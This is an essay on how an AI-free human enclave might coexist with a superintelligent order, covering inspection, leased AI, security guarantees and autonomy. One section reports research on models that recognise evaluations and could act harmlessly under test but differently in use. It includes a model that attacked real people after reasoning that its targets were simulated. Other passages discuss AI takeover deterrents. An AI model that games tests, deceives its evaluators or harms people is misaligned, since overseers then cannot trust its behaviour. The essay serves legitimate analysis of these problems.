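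The same ability would make it easy to monitor everything. Human inspectors leave people alone partly because they are few and get tired. A superintelligence could follow every engineer's conversations at almost no extra expense, and it might guess who was thinking of cheating before they did it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers and centralises computing, but reply that an uncontrolled race would be worse because superintelligence could give a handful of people unrivalled power. That reply is weak when applied to an enclave whose neighbour already has superintelligence.

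How intrusive the inspector becomes would depend heavily on how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed for a dangerous project. While such a project needs thousands of chips, the inspector needs to monitor only data centres. Once a gaming computer is enough, it has to monitor private homes too, unless the order has replaced the residents' machines. A more intelligent inspector could examine less in each place, but it would still have to cover the same number of places.

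Residents would also be unable to confirm that it had deleted the hospital's files, or to tell an honest accusation from a pretext. A treaty could require it to show its evidence to human judges before the order did anything irreversible, but a superintelligence could probably fabricate evidence that no human could fault. People who had moved to the enclave to escape AI might prefer human inspectors who visited the data centre twice a week. These inspectors would miss more, so the order would probably insist on fewer chips in return.

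## What AI could the enclave have without building the forbidden kind?

At least four arrangements are possible between a total ban on AI and complete freedom to build it. An enclave could build limited systems, lease powerful ones from outside, share control of a powerful one with outsiders, or limit itself to defensive technology. It could also combine these, for example by building a speech system for its schools and leasing an AI doctor for its hospitals. All four would leave the residents dependent on outsiders for something, even if only for chips.

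### Tools the residents build themselves

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people could get nearly everything they want from AI without AGI. He defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). Tool AI avoids combining all three at a high level, which should keep it under human control. An auction bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, while AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable but only at one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier. Aguirre would let a tool act by itself only within guaranteed limits, meaning that its makers could state the chance of a failure and justify that estimate.

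Some of the most valuable tools need little computing. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a 100,000th of the operations used for GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so AlphaFold would have needed about 2 × 10^20. That is a fiftieth of the level at which monitoring would start under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and 16 H100 chips could perform that many operations in about nine hours. The enclave's engineers could build something comparable without asking permission if they had the data.

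Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. He concedes that a cure for all diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback, but thinks nearly everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until it could build AGI safely. The argument is weaker for an enclave, because its neighbour already has superintelligence. A patient could die in an enclave hospital of something that doctors across the border can cure. The residents might do best to import the drug that cures it, but not the AI that designed it. Their own doctors could test the drug in trials and keep a stock of it, and nobody could disable it remotely.

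However, a system built as a tool may not remain one. Aguirre warns that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to increase the others, so a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Narrow jobs can also require broad knowledge. A car needs to know a lot about the world to drive reliably, and diagnosing patients is probably similar. Aguirre suggests a design that would use half its computing for general training and half for a speciality, which would give doctors a better tool built on a capable general system. He also suggests joining many limited parts into a system whose work people can follow. Inspectors would then have to judge the assembled system as well as each part, since the whole could be both general and highly capable.

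A narrow tool can also be dangerous. Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it only answered questions. He expects any capability people develop to spread eventually, because AI is software.

### A Māori broadcaster's speech system

Communities much smaller than the invented enclave's two million people have already built AI for themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, developed speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, reports that Te Hiku used only material people had agreed to contribute, from an archive of around 1,000 hours of Māori speech. The contributors still own their recordings. Te Hiku's kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence forbids using the tools for purposes such as discrimination.

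The system is 92 per cent accurate in Māori and 82 per cent in bilingual speech, according to an article republished by Telkom University (2026). Errors more than double when speakers mix languages, but the system is still accurate enough to be useful. An enclave could build a similar system for its schools and archives and decide for itself who may use the recordings, and a surrounding order would have little reason to object.

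Te Hiku had outside help. It used a software toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia, as Lee explains in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. A government ministry funds its seven-year project to help other small language communities build their own tools, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Telkom University's article also describes a newer Māori voice model, which its developer wants to place under the guardianship of three tribes. A company donated the computing power to run it, but only for a year. An enclave could likewise own its data and write its own rules but still depend on the order for chips, which the order could stop selling.

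### Fuel without the centrifuges

Leasing AI from outside would give the enclave far more capable systems than it could build, and its engineers wouldn't need to learn anything dangerous. Many countries similarly buy their reactor fuel from abroad. The fuel is lightly enriched uranium, and the plants that make it can also make material for bombs, so supplier states would rather sell fuel than share the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that most states have found buying enriched uranium cheaper than making it, and that buying raises less suspicion about their motives.

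Buyers still worry that a supplier might cut them off. The IAEA therefore keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metal plant in Kazakhstan, enough to power a large city for three years. A state can buy from the reserve if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it can't get fuel anywhere else. Donors gave about $150 million to set up the reserve and run it for at least ten years. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody had asked for fuel from the reserve since it opened in 2019, so it had not yet been tested in a crisis.

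A similar bank for AI would hold an approved model, and the chips to run it, in case the order stopped its service. But a neutral owner for the bank might be as hard to find as neutral inspectors. The IAEA also won't sell fuel to a state while its board is considering a problem with that state's safeguards. Under the same rule, an AI bank would be closed to the enclave if the order had cut off service because it suspected cheating, which is probably the most likely reason for a cut-off.

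The IAEA stresses that states that buy from the bank keep the right to build their own fuel plants. The United Arab Emirates gave up that option. Its *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) with the United States bars it from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel on its territory. In return, the United States promises only that it "shall endeavor" to take feasible steps to ensure a reliable supply. If the Emirates seriously broke the ban, the United States could stop cooperating, demand its equipment and material back at a fair price, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. It would first have to consider whether the breach was deliberate.

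The Emirates have benefited from this so far. They now run four South Korean-built reactors, which supply about a quarter of their electricity. The agreement also promises them terms no worse than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. A new American agreement with Saudi Arabia may soon test that promise, because it could lead to enrichment there after a two-year study (Arms Control Association, 2026). On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the Saudi agreement to take effect later that month. The Emirates could then ask to reopen their own terms, though the U.S. government promised only to consult them about an amendment. An enclave could ask for a similar promise of terms no worse than any other enclave's, but that promise would be worthless if there were no other enclaves.

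### Nineteen days without Fable 5

An enclave that leased its AI could lose it almost immediately, whereas a reactor can keep running for months after its fuel deliveries stop. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US export control order received on 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from using the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer.

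The programmer Simon Willison had a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. It received a cheerful answer shortly before 7 pm Pacific time and an error message a minute later, about four and a half hours after the order arrived (Willison, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic wrote that the letter didn't detail the government's concern, but that it understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the evidence narrow and the order a misunderstanding. Some "trusted" American organisations got Mythos 5 back before everyone else (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). The government then lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government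 standoff*, 2026).

Most of the people who lost access had done nothing wrong, and many were Americans whom the order didn't cover. An enclave's residents could lose access in the same way if the order suspended all the enclave's services over a dispute about one engineer. Suppose each of the two million residents has six medical consultations a year, and a leased AI handles half of them. A 19-day shutdown would disrupt about 310,000 consultations.

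The order would want a power of recall, and could reasonably argue for it. Anthropic itself thinks a government should be able to block unsafe AI if it follows a transparent and fair process set out in law. The enclave's treaty could require written reasons, some notice, and time to correct an accidental breach. If the order ignored the treaty, a backup would protect patients better than these terms. Anthropic's customers could still use its older models, and the enclave could keep a weaker system of its own and enough human doctors to manage for a month.

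### Sharing the keys

Joint control would make a sudden cut-off harder. The enclave, the order and a neutral party could each hold a key to a powerful AI. Residents would get a better system than they could build themselves, and a say in any changes to it. The fuel bank already divides responsibility more simply, with the IAEA owning the uranium and Kazakhstan operating the site.

The protection depends on how many keyholders have to agree. Suppose each one has a 5 per cent chance in any year of refusing permission for no good reason, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous use when one is proposed.

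| Keys needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance a dangerous use goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 0.01% | 14.3% |

The order would probably insist on requiring all three keys, because it cares most about preventing dangerous uses, but the enclave's hospitals would be much safer if any two were enough. The figures also depend on the keyholders deciding independently. If a superintelligence could persuade or frighten the neutral party, the order would in effect control two keys.

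In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests fitting industrial AI chips with a component that lets them run only if three international bodies all sign every week. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could stop one machine while keeping another running. If the enclave's hospitals and the order's hospitals shared such a lock, the order couldn't switch off the enclave's machines without also switching off its own. The order would never accept this for all its computers, because the enclave could then demand concessions by threatening a shutdown, but it might accept it for a small class of medical computers.

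Somebody would also have to house the machines. According to press reports, the United States might build and run a "black box" enrichment plant under the Saudi agreement, which Saudi staff could not examine. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could still leak, for instance through the Saudi regulator, and that the Saudis might seize the plant if relations broke down. Engineers in an enclave might likewise be tempted to study or seize a shared data centre. The order could guard against seizure with a remote lock, but the enclave would then depend again on a supplier who could switch off its AI.

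Shared decisions can also give the stronger side a veto. Under its nuclear agreement with the United States, South Korea can enrich uranium if a joint commission agrees. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States long opposed South Korean enrichment and changed its position only in November 2025.

### Can defence be separated from attack?

Buterin's main proposal is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means developing technology quickly, but favouring whatever helps people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin argues that democratic and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and that where attack is easy, somebody can pose as everyone's protector and stay in charge permanently. An enclave's founders would fear much the same from their neighbour.

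His examples include air filters, sewage monitoring that detects new viruses, vaccines that any modern hospital could make, and more secure software. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. It fades within two months because filters have already slowed its spread and about 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay at home when their testers detect the virus.

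The objection Buterin found most compelling is that if superintelligence were six years away, people couldn't finish building these defences first, so they would also have to slow down dangerous AI. An enclave founded after a handover would start even later.

A defence-only rule is fairly easy to apply to finished products such as air filters, which have no obvious use as weapons. It is much harder to apply to the AI that designs the products, because the knowledge of viruses a model needs to design vaccines may also enable it to make viruses more dangerous.

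Software is the clearest example, because finding a flaw is the first step both to fixing it and to exploiting it. This overlap was central to the Fable 5 dispute. As Anthropic understood it, the method that alarmed the government was mainly to ask the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other models could do the same and that defenders rely on such work every day. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but its description shows why a rule based on the request fails. A hospital's technician and a thief could both ask for the repair, and the thief could study the answer to see what was broken.

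Anthropic tried to block harmful requests, and many users complained that its safeguards were too broad. It also suspects that no developer can currently make such safeguards perfect. The enclave could do somewhat better by letting its model examine only the enclave's own code and fix flaws without showing them to anyone. But if the order's hospitals ran the same programs, they would have the same flaws.

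Even a purely defensive AI would struggle against a much stronger attacker. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, the defender fixes each with probability d, and the attacker finds each with probability a. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw is 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^50. If the defender fixes 99 per cent of flaws (d = 0.99), the risk is about 5 per cent against a criminal who finds a tenth of them (a = 0.1) and about 40 per cent against a superintelligence that finds them all (a = 1).

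Mathematical proof could avoid some of these problems. Aguirre wants AI tools to rewrite software in forms that people can verify as secure. A proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw would help an attacker little. The enclave could accept the program and its proof from the order's superintelligence and check them with a simple program of its own, so residents would not have to trust the AI that wrote them. But the proof would cover only the properties residents had thought to specify, and it would not prevent theft by other means, such as bribing a guard.

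### Medicine, culture and self-defence

Which arrangement suits an enclave depends on what its residents want from AI.

| Arrangement | Medicine | Its own culture | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own limited systems | Useful, but behind the outside world | Good, with control of the data | Some help against criminals |
| Supplied AI | Best, until the supply stops | Capable, on the supplier's terms | None against the supplier |
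| Joint system | Nearly as good, harder to cut off | Shared control | Only what outsiders approve |
| Defensive technology only | Prevents epidemics, treats few illnesses | Little | Good against disease and criminals |

An enclave that mainly wants medicine should probably lease AI, or share control of it if the order agrees, while importing drugs and keeping a backup. For that backup, residents would have to keep paying for doctors who seemed unnecessary most of the time. Doctors who rarely treated anyone would lose their skills, so the hospitals might reserve some ordinary cases for them.

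For an enclave that wants its AI to reflect its own culture, Te Hiku's approach looks better than a lease. Residents could choose the recordings, correct the errors and refuse uses they disliked. They might still want outside help, since a larger model would probably handle mixed or unusual speech better. Te Hiku's licence governs its partnerships with outside agencies, according to the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. If a partner breaks the terms, Te Hiku can go to New Zealand's courts, but an enclave that sent its recordings to the order might have no such recourse.

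An enclave that wants to defend itself has the hardest choice. Filters, vaccines and verified software would protect it against epidemics, thieves and perhaps a hostile neighbour of its own size, and the order might gladly supply them. But if the residents mainly fear the order itself, none of the four arrangements would help much, because the order has far greater resources.

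## Could an unarmed enclave rely on a promise of protection?

If the residents could not defend themselves against the surrounding order, they would have to rely on its promises. A security guarantee is a stronger party's promise to defend, or at least not to attack, a party that has given up arms. An enclave would need both promises, because the order could attack it directly or fail to stop someone else from attacking it.

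The enclave would dismantle its AI programme now, but the order would have to keep its promise for as long as the enclave exists, when the residents have nothing left to withhold. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The order could sign sincerely and still find, fifty years later, that it would gain by breaking its word. Residents who foresee this may refuse to disarm, even if the bargain would have left both sides better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon counts such problems among the main reasons states fight wars that harm them both.

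### What a betrayal would have to be worth

Suppose the enclave is worth 1 to the order each year, perhaps because its residents do useful work. The order discounts the future at 0.95 a year, so next year's benefit counts as 0.95 today and the following year's as about 0.90. If the order breaks its promise, it makes a single gain and loses every later benefit. Those benefits add up to

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19.

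The order therefore keeps its promise only if it would gain less than 19 by breaking it. In general, the gain must be less than bδ/(1 − δ), where b is the yearly benefit and δ is the discount factor.

| Enclave's yearly value to the order | Limit at a discount factor of 0.95 | Limit at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 999 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 99.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 9.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if an AI civilisation planned for billions of years and was therefore very patient, a slightly useful enclave would be less safe than the last column suggests, because the gains from betrayal could also continue forever. If the order seized the enclave's coast and used it every year from then on, patience would make the coast more valuable too. The order would then mostly compare the coast's yearly yield with the residents'.

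The enclave's usefulness would probably also decline as the AIs improved. If it fell by 10 per cent a year, the limit at a discount factor of 0.95 would start at about 5.9 instead of 19, even though the enclave would still be worth 1 that year. After 20 years the limit would be about 0.7. If the effort of protecting the residents outweighed their usefulness, the yearly benefit would be negative, and a patient order would have even more reason to leave.

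Once the enclave is no longer useful to the order, something else has to make the order keep its promise. The order might care about the residents, third parties might punish it for betraying them, or its AIs might have a built-in constraint that prevents them from breaking their word.

### Ukraine's six promises

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads. It demanded security guarantees in return for giving them up, but Euromaidan Press (2014) notes that the final agreement did not provide them. On 5 December 1994 the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Budapest Memorandum* (1994), in which the three nuclear powers promised to:

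1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows;
3. refrain from economic coercion designed to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests;
4. seek immediate help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
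5. not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state;
6. consult with Ukraine if a question arose about these commitments.

The Budapest Memorandum does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Its English title refers to "security assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for guarantees, and all three texts are equally valid. But its six points are the same in all three languages. France and China later gave Ukraine similar assurances separately.

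Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014, and Russia refused to take part. In both years, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against it. The fourth promise would not have applied anyway, since Russia had not used nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine weapons and money, which was more than they had promised, but they did not send troops to fight.

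Whether Ukraine could have used the warheads is still disputed. Moscow controlled the launch codes. Soviet engineers had designed the long-range missiles to hit the United States, not a neighbour, and Ukraine had no industry for making or replacing warheads. But Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles, and its specialists might have replaced the Russian controls, given time and money. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) describes Ukraine's technical means as considerable but stresses the severe political consequences of keeping the weapons.

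The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons on its territory, because it could not hold off Russia with conventional forces and nobody would give it a meaningful guarantee. He was right about the guarantee, but keeping the weapons might also have failed. Russia might have attacked before Ukraine gained control of them, and Western governments might have isolated Ukraine.

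A half-built AI could put an enclave's founders in a similar position. It wouldn't protect them yet, but it would give the order a reason to bargain with them and a reason to strike before they finished it.

### Libya and South Africa

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and his longer-range missiles. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions and later restored full diplomatic relations. Neither the United States nor Britain promised to defend him, though Britain did promise in 2006 to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons.

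In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces advanced on rebels in Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. American, French and British forces began bombing, NATO took command, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's government quickly cited Libya as proof that disarming invites attack, and Iranian politicians who want to leave the nuclear treaty can make the same argument.

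Gaddafi had been far from building a bomb, with much of his enrichment equipment still in crates. A bomb would not have prevented the uprising, but it might have made foreign governments hesitate to join in. They intervened because of how he treated his own people, not because they had planned in 2003 to overthrow him once he disarmed. An order could similarly turn against an enclave years after promising not to attack it, over its treatment of dissidents or digital minds. The promise would therefore need to state which internal abuses, if any, would cancel it.

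South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990 without receiving any guarantee of protection. The Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, so the government had much less to fear. Many people also suspect that white leaders did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and nobody has attacked it since. It kept weapons-grade uranium from the programme, under international inspection.

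No one promised to fight for any of these three countries when they disarmed, so they are poor evidence about how well a real defence guarantee would hold up. They do suggest that the neighbours' aims mattered more than the wording of any promise. South Africa had no promise, but no enemy was about to invade it. Ukraine had a signed promise from a neighbour that later wanted its land. An enclave in a remote galaxy might be as safe as South Africa, but one on a coast that the order could use would be closer to Ukraine.

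### A promise that could last for millions of years

Human guarantees often fail because the people who made them leave office. Boris Yeltsin signed the Budapest Memorandum for Russia, and his successor, Vladimir Putin, ordered the invasion of Ukraine. AIs might avoid this problem. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

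Such an institution would store its founding rules digitally, with enough error correction to preserve every detail. It could also keep copies of the minds that originally understood the rules, and run them again whenever later AIs disagreed about what a rule meant or seemed to have drifted from its original meaning. Backups in many places would protect it from disasters. The institution would have to be strong enough to defeat any outsider who tried to overthrow it, and its builders would have to know how to give AIs the goals they intended.

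An order that locked in its promise in this way would be far more reliable than a government that might lose the next election. The AI that enforces the ban in KH's AI-free galaxy would have to be something like this. But locking in a promise would not make it sincere, and would preserve any mistakes in its drafting. If the order locked in something like the fourth Budapest promise, the enclave could still be limited, a million years later, to receiving help only if its attacker used a particular weapon. The ban itself might also become permanent, and remain in force after the danger that justified it had disappeared.

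### Safety through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein look for an arrangement that present-day humans and the first AGIs, before any handover, would each have a selfish reason to keep. In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

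A contract not to fight would not help, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no courts left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then make small, enforceable trades, such as computing power for a vaccine. In their example, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and an attack ends all trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

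This sum ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein expect that discounting would generally just mean more rounds were necessary, but that is true only for very patient traders. At a discount factor of 0.95 a round, even an endless series of trades is worth only 60, counting the first in full. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the factor is above 0.9994. Frequent trade can solve this problem. If the factor is 0.95 a year, monthly trade is worth about 700 altogether, but daily trade is worth about 21,000. So an enclave would be safest if it traded constantly with the order and had little worth seizing.

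The enclave would also need to keep producing something the order wanted. Salib and Goldstein think humans might manage this even if AIs were better at every task. For example, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling a robot would take chip time it could put to more valuable use. If it was short of energy instead, people would be competing with it for energy, and it would have an incentive to let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade gives no protection against an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could attack with almost no loss to itself. An order of superintelligences facing two million unarmed people would be close to that powerful.

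They also explain why a bare promise of safety is hard to believe. If humans promised not to harm AIs, they would be giving something up and getting little back, so the AIs would expect them to break the promise when keeping it became burdensome. After a handover of power to AIs, the enclave would have the same reason to doubt a promise from the AIs.

England's medieval Jews had this kind of protector in the king, who protected them because he could tax them. A law of 1181 forbade them to own mail armour. Edward I expelled them in 1290, which Salib and Goldstein mention as a warning about people whose agreements the powerful can cancel. By then royal taxes had ruined much of the community, so the king had little left to gain from protecting it, and Parliament granted him a large tax around the time of the expulsion.

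Law could still help an enclave if the society around it had many members, including AIs and the humans who had joined them. Salib and Goldstein argue that law coordinates large numbers of people who would otherwise act separately. Foreigners in the United States can't vote in federal elections, yet judges routinely enforce their contracts. Law could protect an enclave in the same way, because a faction that wanted to seize it would have to persuade courts, police and neighbours to disregard the law together. This protection would be much weaker if a single AI controlled all of them.

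### Can anyone test the guarantor?

The residents would want evidence that the AIs meant to keep their word. Developers already look for such evidence by putting models in invented situations and watching what they do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Tests are also becoming harder to interpret, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

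Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a deceptive AI able to recognise tests could appear harmless during them and act differently once in use. Suspecting a test may not change a model's behaviour, but it has already limited what evaluators can learn. According to Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*, Apollo had found no flagrant misalignment, but the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

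Anthropic has also looked for the effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers linked internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

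*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to count on an AI to behave well just because it always thinks someone is checking. During one of AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It seems to have used its belief that it was in a test as an excuse for attacking.

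Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An enclave's negotiators could therefore get an accurate answer from a guarantor about which actions would harm the residents and still not know whether it would take them.

How much a clean test record proves depends on why a treacherous AI would fail a test. Suppose the residents think there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI protecting them is treacherous, and that a treacherous AI would fail 4 per cent of tests. If these failures were independent, it would have only a 1.7 per cent chance of passing 100 tests, and a perfect record would reduce the residents' estimate to about 0.2 per cent. But a treacherous AI that waited to act until it was certain the enclave was defenceless would pass all 100, so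 the estimate would stay at 10 per cent. To catch it, the residents would have to convince a superintelligence that they had disarmed when they had not.

Evaluators could instead examine the AI's internal workings, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to have that access. The residents could demand it in the treaty, but they might not understand what they found without an advanced AI of their own, which the ban would forbid. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. These results concern today's models. Much better methods may exist by the time of a handover, but if they don't, the founders would be signing the treaty largely on trust.

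### Several guarantors, hostages or a deterrent

Ten signatories guaranteed Åland, and the founders could likewise ask several powers to guarantee the enclave. If each of three guarantors had an independent 30 per cent chance of abandoning the enclave, the chance of all three doing so would be 2.7 per cent. If they ran copies of the same AI, the copies might all make the same decision, and the chance could be as high as 30 per cent. Each guarantor would also have to be strong enough to stop the others, which is plausible if the order has split into rival blocs but not if one AI rules everything. The treaty should let each guarantor act alone, since Ukraine's guarantors had to go to the UN Security Council, where the attacker held a veto.

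Future AIs might also act as guarantors. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public norm that anyone who breaks an agreement on AI should lose more than they gained. A later superintelligence that knew of the norm might enforce it, so anyone who cheated by building one would risk being punished by it. If the norm covered promises to enclaves, it might make the order's present AIs hesitate to betray an enclave in case their successors disapproved. Manheim concedes that a badly aligned AI might not care. The norm would still be worth having, because it needs no weapons and little extra machinery.

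A hostage is something valuable that the guarantor loses if it breaks its word. In the repeated game, a hostage worth 20 would raise the limit from 19 to 39, and it would still be worth 20 after the enclave had stopped being useful. Medieval rulers sometimes handed over their sons as hostages. A digital mind would make a poor hostage if the order kept a backup, and unarmed residents could hardly stop the order from taking back whatever it had deposited. Threatening an innocent person is also morally objectionable. A gentler version would have many of the order's members live in the enclave by choice. American troops in West Berlin served a similar purpose during the Cold War. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed Americans and probably drawn the United States into a war.

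The enclave could also keep a deterrent that would reduce what a conqueror gained, even if it could not prevent defeat. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AIs valued if they took over. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20 per cent of everything. Even if the order were certain to win, it would end up with only 80 per cent, so it would do better to avoid war by leaving the enclave any share below 20 per cent.

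To deter an indifferent order from removing the enclave, the dead hand would have to threaten to destroy at least as much as the order would gain by removing it. The earlier estimate put the resources needed to keep Earth livable and police the enclave at about 1,100 trillionths of everything the order would ever have, or about 90 galaxies on KH's estimate of the reachable universe. Only something like vacuum decay could do that much damage, and outsiders would be right to forbid a device that could trigger it. A much smaller threat might be enough soon after a handover, when the order was still confined to Earth and policing took about a ten-thousandth of its economy. The deterrent would therefore work best in the first years and weaken as the order expanded, much as the residents' usefulness would.

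## Does the ban hollow out the autonomy the enclave was meant to secure?

Suppose the enclave of two million signs the treaty, and for fifty years the surrounding order enforces a narrow version of the ban. Its inspectors visit only the data centre, the medicines arrive on time, and no outsider interferes with the parliament, the schools or the courts. Whether the residents govern themselves depends on what autonomy is, and three well-known accounts of it give different answers.

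### Nobody in the way

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's idea of negative liberty concerns how large an area a person or group has in which to act without interference from others. The fortunate enclave has a very large one. Its residents may not build advanced AI or arm themselves, and they have outsiders in their data centre, but they decide almost everything else. On this account, a narrow ban takes away little of their freedom.

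The ban reduces the freedom of every resident, including those who never wanted AI. If people were free whenever they could do what they wanted, a contented slave would be free. Defenders of negative liberty therefore count every option a person might want as part of that person's freedom. On this view, the million and a half residents who would never use advanced AI have lost the same option as the engineers.

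On Berlin's account, the reason nobody interferes makes no difference to freedom. Residents would be equally free under an order that holds back because a court would stop it and under one that has had no reason to act yet.

### Living at a neighbour's discretion

That difference matters a great deal to the philosopher Philip Pettit. He defines freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is never used. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's test, by which someone dominates another person to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, repeats Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets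 it go where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment.

The enclave is in the horse's position, even after fifty good years. Sparrow argues that people living under even a friendly superintelligence would be like the pets of a kind owner. Power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful must justify what they do and the people affected must be able to stop them if the justification fails. The order might give the residents excellent reasons for everything it does, but they could not stop it.

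This kind of dependence can change what a parliament does. Sparrow notes that people at somebody's mercy try to guess that person's wishes and avoid offending them. The enclave's parliament might drop a tax on imported goods because a few members were worried about the medicines. The order might never have heard of the tax, yet its power would have decided the vote. Pettit argues more generally in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* that citizens don't fully control their own state if an outside power can dominate it.

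Pettit's account is a much stronger objection to the order's power than to the ban. He thinks each free people should have secure "sovereign liberties", limited to those that all peoples can exercise at once without harming one another. Building an AI that might escape control would hardly qualify. A rule against it could therefore leave every people free if it bound them all and they shared in making it. The enclave's ban, however, binds only the enclave, which may have signed because it had nowhere else to go. Yet lifting the ban would not end the order's domination of the residents, because the order would still have power over them.

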